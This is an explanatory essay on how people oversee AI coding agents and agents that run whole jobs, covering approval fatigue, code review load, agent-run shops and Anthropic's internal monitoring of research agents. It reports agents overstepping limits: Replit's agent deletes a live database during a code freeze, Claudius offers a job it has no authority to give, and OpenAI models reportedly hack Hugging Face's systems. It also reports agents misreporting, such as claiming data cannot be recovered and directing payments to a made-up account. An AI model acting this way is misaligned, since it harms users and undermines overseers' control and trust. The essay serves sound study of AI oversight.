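Habit could explain the growth in automatic approval, since people tire of answering the same request. Some users may also have wanted more automation from the start and only later found the setting, because Claude Code required approval of every action by default at the time. But habit alone doesn't explain why experienced users interrupted more often, and that increase counts against the idea that they had stopped paying attention.

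The available evidence suggests that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, not easier ones that they could let it run on without trusting it any more than before. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average value rose by 27 per cent. People who seemed expert in the subject of their task also set off about 12 agent actions with each message, compared with five for novices. But the value rose across all users, and someone can be an expert in accounting and new to Claude Code, so neither figure directly describes long-standing users. If those users did take on harder tasks, that could itself explain the extra interruptions, because harder tasks need more help from a person.

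Selection is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users give up the product, the share who let it run rises from 20 to 40 per cent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The study's comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so these users were hardly typical. Anthropic could separate learning from selection by following the same people from their first session.

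At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the coding agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have learned when to leave the agent alone, but the agent also improved, so they had less to correct.

### One dangerous command

To find out whether people stop an agent at the right moments, someone has to know which actions are wrong. Anthropic did this in a study it reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary request for approval changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage, because the command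 never ran.)

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The company that ran this study sells the agent and was about to stop asking users for approval by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose customer records are at stake may read more carefully than someone in a test environment where nothing can go wrong. But even if real developers refused three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

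The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate. It may be due to fatigue, which would fit Bainbridge's argument that people cannot watch for rare events for long. But testers who click without reading also get through 50 requests sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Some of the decline could therefore come from these testers making up a larger share of those who saw the command late in a session.

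Anthropic also reports that its ordinary users approved 97 per cent of requests to take an action but rejected 39 per cent of plans. An attentive developer would also approve nearly all actions, since most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users can reject a plan to have it revised, so not every rejected plan was a bad one. Still, people evidently engage with plans, and they have more to contribute to them than to individual actions. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

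Approving every action is a poor use of attention, even for a conscientious developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer spends five seconds on each request. If she catches dangerous commands as often as the testers did, she would spend about ten hours reading requests for each one she stopped. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the requests or told the program to stop requesting approval for commands.

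In August 2026, the company changed the default for most of its subscribers from user approval of each action to an automated check.

### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

Faster agents produce more finished changes for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests (changes added to the shared code) per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

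It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Merged changes per engineer rose by a similar factor, 2.3. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46 per cent to the tools in their more cautious estimate, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

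The company's output of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

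Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 changes' worth of work.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed automatically | 19 | 260 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The extra human reviews were mostly approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read those changes carefully before approving them, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

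The company kept up by letting more of the work bypass its reviewers, not by speeding up careful review. Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first work to merge in 2026, up from at least 63 earlier. Changes labelled as written by AI spent about 20 per cent longer in review than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

This did not visibly lower quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the old reviews may not have been preventing much harm. But these measures miss security holes that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Reviewing also teaches people how their colleagues' code works. A team that stops reading most of its code may not notice that it has lost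 this knowledge until a person has to fix something the agent cannot.

The company was unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to start using the tools, so other firms may see smaller effects. A broader study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from the most prolific contributors. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors who appear to run many agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Their work was therefore already reviewed less often than other people's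 before they had such agents.

AI can also help the reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of surveyed developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review. Using AI for review did not remove the difficulties that came with the larger volume, perhaps because overloaded teams are the ones that adopt it, as the interviews suggested. Only 25 per cent used AI to decide which changes deserved more attention, although the breast screening trials suggest that sorting cases can save a lot of work.

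Since September 2026, projects have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the number they require for a pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default. If a team that requires one approval turns it on, the team could merge a change that no second person has read, even though its approval rule hasn't changed.

### Eleven warnings and one database

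Some mistakes by coding agents cause damage before anyone reviews the finished change. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

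Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr's own account. The agent could still change the database because Replit's platform used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin's team had assumed were separate. He had the right to order a freeze but no means of enforcing it, so his authority was only formal, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he restored it himself. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and some reports repeated this as an explanation. A language model can produce such a sentence whether or not it describes what happened inside the model, so the message is poor evidence of the cause. For design, the cause that matters is simply that the system allowed the agent to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted this and said that such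 a deletion "should never be possible".

An instruction works only if the agent follows it every time. If an agent obeys a ban 99.9 per cent of the time, and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 occasions is about 63 per cent. Giving eleven warnings instead of one may make a violation less likely, but can't make it impossible. Database permissions don't depend on the agent's obedience, because the database rejects a forbidden command whatever the agent tries to do.

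Replit chose the second kind of protection. Tom's Hardware reports that Masad said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the live one, although it can usually read a copy of the live one. Replit also announced a mode in which users can discuss plans with the agent without risking the code. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted they would make a code freeze enforceable, since a freeze covers the code as well as the data.

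Some danger remains even with the permission. When the user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent has renamed a column of customer addresses, for example, the user must confirm that the change is a rename, or the live data in that column is lost. Replit therefore flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test them on a copy. It applies them only after she approves, which she does once per release.

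Blocking an action also has a drawback. Replit's agent can't correct an error in the live data, so a person has to make the edit. That restriction is reasonable for a customer database, but applying it to every file in a project would leave the agent with nothing to do.

### Which decisions deserve a person

The evidence from plans, commands and finished changes supports asking people to approve only a few decisions, chosen by their consequences. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before these actions would ask eight times in 1,000. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified each action separately, and a series of harmless-looking steps can do harm together. But it suggests that most requests for approval concern things a developer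 could undo.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the team. Lemkin recovered his data because it could be restored, although the agent had said it couldn't. A team that keeps backups and has practised restoring them can let an agent take more actions without asking. If an agent never needs a dangerous power, the team should remove that power rather than ask someone to approve each use. That leaves actions that the agent sometimes needs to take and nobody can easily undo. Anthropic has replaced most approvals with an automated check, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

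The person also needs enough context to refuse. If a request shows only a database command, the developer has to work out its effects in the middle of another task. A better request would show that the command permanently deletes 1,206 customer records, that the last backup is nine hours old, and that she had asked the agent only to change the colour of a button. She could then see the problem without knowing the command. Ordinary software should supply the number of records and the age of the backup, since an agent's account may be wrong, as it was at Replit. If she doesn't answer, the agent should leave the records alone and continue with other work.

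Plans are worth reviewing for similar reasons. A task has one plan and perhaps hundreds of actions, and the plan shows what the actions are for. The agent may not follow an approved plan, so the developer still needs to limit what the agent can do and check the result.

For finished changes, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which ones can skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The length of a change is a poor basis for that decision, because a single line that determines who can see customer records deserves more attention than 500 lines that rearrange a page. A team could require a written comment on any change to payments, passwords or the deletion of data, and have people read a random sample of the rest to find out what the automated reviewers miss.

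The list has to fit the time reviewers have. If a team's reviewers can carefully read 20 changes a week but its rules require them to review 60, the team has to find more reviewers or have its agents produce fewer changes that need review.

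## AI agents given whole jobs

A coding agent normally gets one task at a time, and a developer decides what it should do next. Some companies have instead given an agent a goal and a continuing job, such as running a shop at a profit. The agent then chooses its own tasks, so the people in charge have to decide beforehand what it may do without asking, and notice when it does the job badly. The best-documented examples are a few small shops and the research departments of AI companies.

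### A shop in the lunchroom

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who wrote to it on the office messaging system. It could also search the web, keep notes and ask for help by email.

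Andon Labs' staff did the physical work of restocking the shelves. They also posed as the wholesaler, without telling the AI agent, Claudius. Claudius could change prices and give discounts on its own, so it had both formal and real authority over most of what determined whether the shop made money.

The agent lost money, and its steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for one as a joke, others wanted them too, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave some goods away. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

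Correcting the agent had little lasting effect. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made no sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but resumed offering them within days. At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this behaviour.

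Anthropic blames most of the losses on Claude's training to be helpful, which made the agent too ready to agree, and on its lack of basic tools, such as a record of its dealings with each customer. Many of the customers were also trying to make the agent misbehave for fun. Ordinary office workers would probably have cost the shop less, though strangers with real money to gain might have cost it more.

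### A manager agent and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which losing weeks became rare and the business opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given the agent, Claudius, a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect a customer's money before ordering, but it still could not pay suppliers, so it had to go to a person before every purchase.

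Anthropic also divided the work among several agents. One, called Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise. Another, Seymour Cash, became chief executive. It set sales targets for Claudius, and financial decisions needed Seymour Cash's approval.

The new chief executive usually approved requests to go easy on a customer. It refused more than a hundred, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On $10 items, one refund costs the shop as much as five discounts of 20 per cent, so the agents may have given away as much as before in a different form. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

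Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion delivery months ahead, both agents were ready to sign, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights the agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of business.

A fixed procedure helped more. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices and waiting times increased, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that had the greatest effect. It also considers Clothius a success, partly because each agent then had a clearly separate job.

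This ranking is Anthropic's judgement rather than a test result. The company changed the models, tools, instructions and roles over the same months, while its staff grew tired of asking for discounts. There is still good reason to believe the ranking, because the procedure made the agent fetch information it would otherwise have lacked, whereas the manager mostly looked at the same information in the same way as the agent.

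Neither change taught the agents who had authority over which decisions. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted his way, and Claudius believed him. It then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone. The pay it offered, $10 an hour, was below California's minimum wage. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

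### Shops where an agent directs people

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents staff to manage. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that the company took on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and told it to run the business. Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and interviewed and hired the staff. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

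The agents often made mistakes that anyone in the room would have avoided. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna got work schedules wrong and placed large, unnecessary orders. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of both purchases. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They could have stopped most of these orders if Mona had needed their approval to buy anything for the first time.

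A clerk at the San Francisco shop, quoted by Slashdot from *IEEE Spectrum*, said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI, Luna, had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off. This is Aghion and Tirole's gap between formal and real authority with the usual positions reversed, since the software gives the instructions and the person, who can see the room, decides which of them to follow.

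Luna's first dismissal shows how hard it can be to say who made a decision. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that an employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, though it did issue warnings and arrange extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. People had also decided when to ask Luna for an assessment, which employee it should assess and what question it should answer.

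Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. One case can't show whether agents are generally more lenient, but this one does show a weakness in remembering past decisions. That weakness matters more in a continuing job than in a single task, because a manager has to keep track of what it decided months earlier.

None of these businesses had made a profit when reporters looked at them. By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. The Stockholm café had taken in a little over $5,700 by May and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Andon Labs ran no similar shop under a human manager, and new shops often lose money at first, so these losses don't measure how much worse an agent is than a person. The founders say they run the shops to find out where agents fail, and they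 monitor every interaction. In September the company announced software that lets other people hand a business to an agent, and those owners may not monitor it as closely.

### How much research Claude leads

AI companies have given agents a larger share of a more valuable job, developing the next generation of AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and put it into use with nobody involved.

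Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. People still make important decisions when Claude leads, because someone writes the instruction and can reject the result.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as staff messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI has done. A model might give Claude too much credit. The records could also favour Claude, since they include everything an agent does but may miss ideas that researchers never write down. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to come only from such errors, but the exact level is doubtful.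 Anthropic could check it by having outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks.

An outside review of an earlier Anthropic report gives some reason for caution. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that the evidence did not adequately support what the company's February risk report concluded about automated research. One problem was a survey about the use of the model, which had a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. The new index partly answers this criticism by using records of work instead of a survey. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it, so a company should start worrying before AL5.

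About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. A second automated system reads the records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Since the system flags one or two records in every thousand, this process brings people only about one record in every one to two million. (The staff who gave the agents their tasks may read more.)

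A low rate of blocked actions is as hard to interpret as a low count of overrides. Anthropic could test the monitor by planting forbidden actions, much as it tested people with one dangerous command. Such checks matter because agents in these companies have already exceeded their authority. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

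### An intern that needs help

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. This is less than a whole job, because a whole research job also includes helping to decide what is worth studying.

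Help Net Security's report on the announcement adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. So a task can count as a success for the agent even if it would have failed without a person. Such an agent may still save a lot of time. Suppose it completes 100 tasks that would each take a researcher six hours, and people help with 55 of them for half an hour each (the half hour is invented). They spend about 28 hours on work that would have taken them 600. But someone who knows the subject has to be available and notice when the agent goes wrong, and any failed tasks take up time too.

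Both companies measured their own products, and both have incentives to report rapid progress. Evidence from other sources is less favorable, though it is also limited.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. The original authors knew the questions better than anyone, which made them demanding judges, but they may also have preferred their own approach. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete every step of a research project without producing research that experts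 accept.

People can have trouble judging AI's research output even when they work alongside the AI. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, asked twelve researchers at Microsoft to write an empirical paper in 100 minutes. The researchers worked in three teams of four, with whatever AI tools they liked, and a silent observer in each team recorded what happened to the AI's output. The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and changed five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

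A missing record doesn't prove that nobody checked the output, because someone may have judged it privately or the observer may have been too busy to write it down. But the teams' own comments suggest that some output went unchecked. One team said it had "no time to consume AI generated results", and two said they had pushed ahead instead of checking quality. After half an hour, one team stopped using AI to design its experiment. In another, Claude wrote a summary full of abbreviations that the other members could not follow because they had not seen the conversation it came from.

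Sankaran and Banerjee also gave the problem to an automated system that worked without people. It finished a complete draft in the time that remained, but nobody scored its paper or the teams' papers for quality. The study also had no team without AI for comparison, so the deadline alone may explain much of the trouble. When Sankaran and Banerjee asked what should change, all three teams wanted to do one stage at a time instead of working in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model. The software company whose reviewers could not keep up with its coding agents had a similar problem over more than a year, so the short deadline is less likely to explain everything.

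### How many agents one person can supervise

Long before AI, managers faced a limit on how many workers each could effectively supervise, known as the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI agents. Under this proposal, the limit is how many agents a person can oversee without becoming too tired or missing too many errors. It should be smaller for critical work and can be larger for routine work.

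Suppose a supervisor can spend 360 minutes a day on careful checking. Her span of control, the number of agents she can supervise, is roughly 360 divided by the minutes of checking each agent needs a day. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Tasks each agent finishes per day | Share she checks | Minutes per check | Agents she can supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All | 15 | 6 |
| 8 | All | 15 | 3 |
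| 4 | All | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | One in four | 15 | 24 |

If agents work twice as fast, a supervisor can oversee only half as many, unless their work also becomes easier to check. If each person can supervise six agents, 30,000 agents would need 5,000 people who do nothing but check their work. A company with that many agents has to check only some of their work or leave most of the checking to software. Software that runs on the same model as the agents could repeat their mistakes, as Seymour Cash did with the onions.

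### Responsibility along a chain of agents

An agent with a whole job may pass parts of it to other agents, which can pass them on again. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating includes handing over authority and settling who answers for the result, as well as splitting up the work. If nobody settles who answers for the result, there may be no one responsible for a failure at the end of the chain.

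Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions a subordinate follows without thinking about them. Current models have a wide zone, since they generally comply with anything their safety training does not forbid. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass down a whole chain of agents. If each handover preserves the original intention 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure), about 23 per cent of jobs that pass through five handovers will end up wrong. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and either question it or ask a person. An agent trained to be agreeable may not do this, especially if the request comes from a more capable agent.

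The proposal also includes several checks before a task is handed over. Whoever delegates should first make sure someone can verify the result and, if that is too difficult, split the task until each part can be verified. The instructions should state the agent's role, the resources it may use and how often it must report. The agent should have to prove it can do the task before receiving it, for example with a digital certificate. Actions that nobody can undo need stricter limits. Because these steps take time and money, Tomašev and colleagues would skip them for short, low-risk tasks.

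Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principles when an agent delegates to a person. Delivery and ride-hailing companies already use software to assign work and set targets, and they cite research that links this practice to stress and worse jobs. They want contracts that protect the worker as well as whoever assigns the work, for example with compensation if a task is cancelled. Andon Labs gave its shop staff a simpler form of protection by employing them itself.

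### Which parts have been tested

The framework as a whole is a proposal. It includes markets in which agents would bid for tasks and contracts that would automatically impose penalties, but these are still only designs. Researchers have studied span of control among human workers for decades, but a company can't use their results to work out how many agents one person can oversee, because agents work at different speeds from people and make different mistakes.

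Some evidence supports the simpler parts. In Kotalwar et al.'s experiment with simulated colleagues, a team did better when it wrote down who knew what and required approval for some actions. Project Vend had no comparison group, but it supports giving each agent a separate role, making it look facts up before it commits to a price, and keeping a person between the agent and the money. Its use of a chief executive is evidence against assuming that another layer of management will help. The dismissal at Andon Market supports making a named person responsible for the agent, because the agent did not notice that it had stopped applying its own policy.

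An agent's results are harder to verify in research than in a shop, where the shopkeeper can compare a price with a supplier's invoice. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify and therefore needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Dividing the research into smaller tasks helps only partly. A laboratory can check whether an agent's code runs and whether its figures match the data, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study managed all the engineering and experts still rejected their work.
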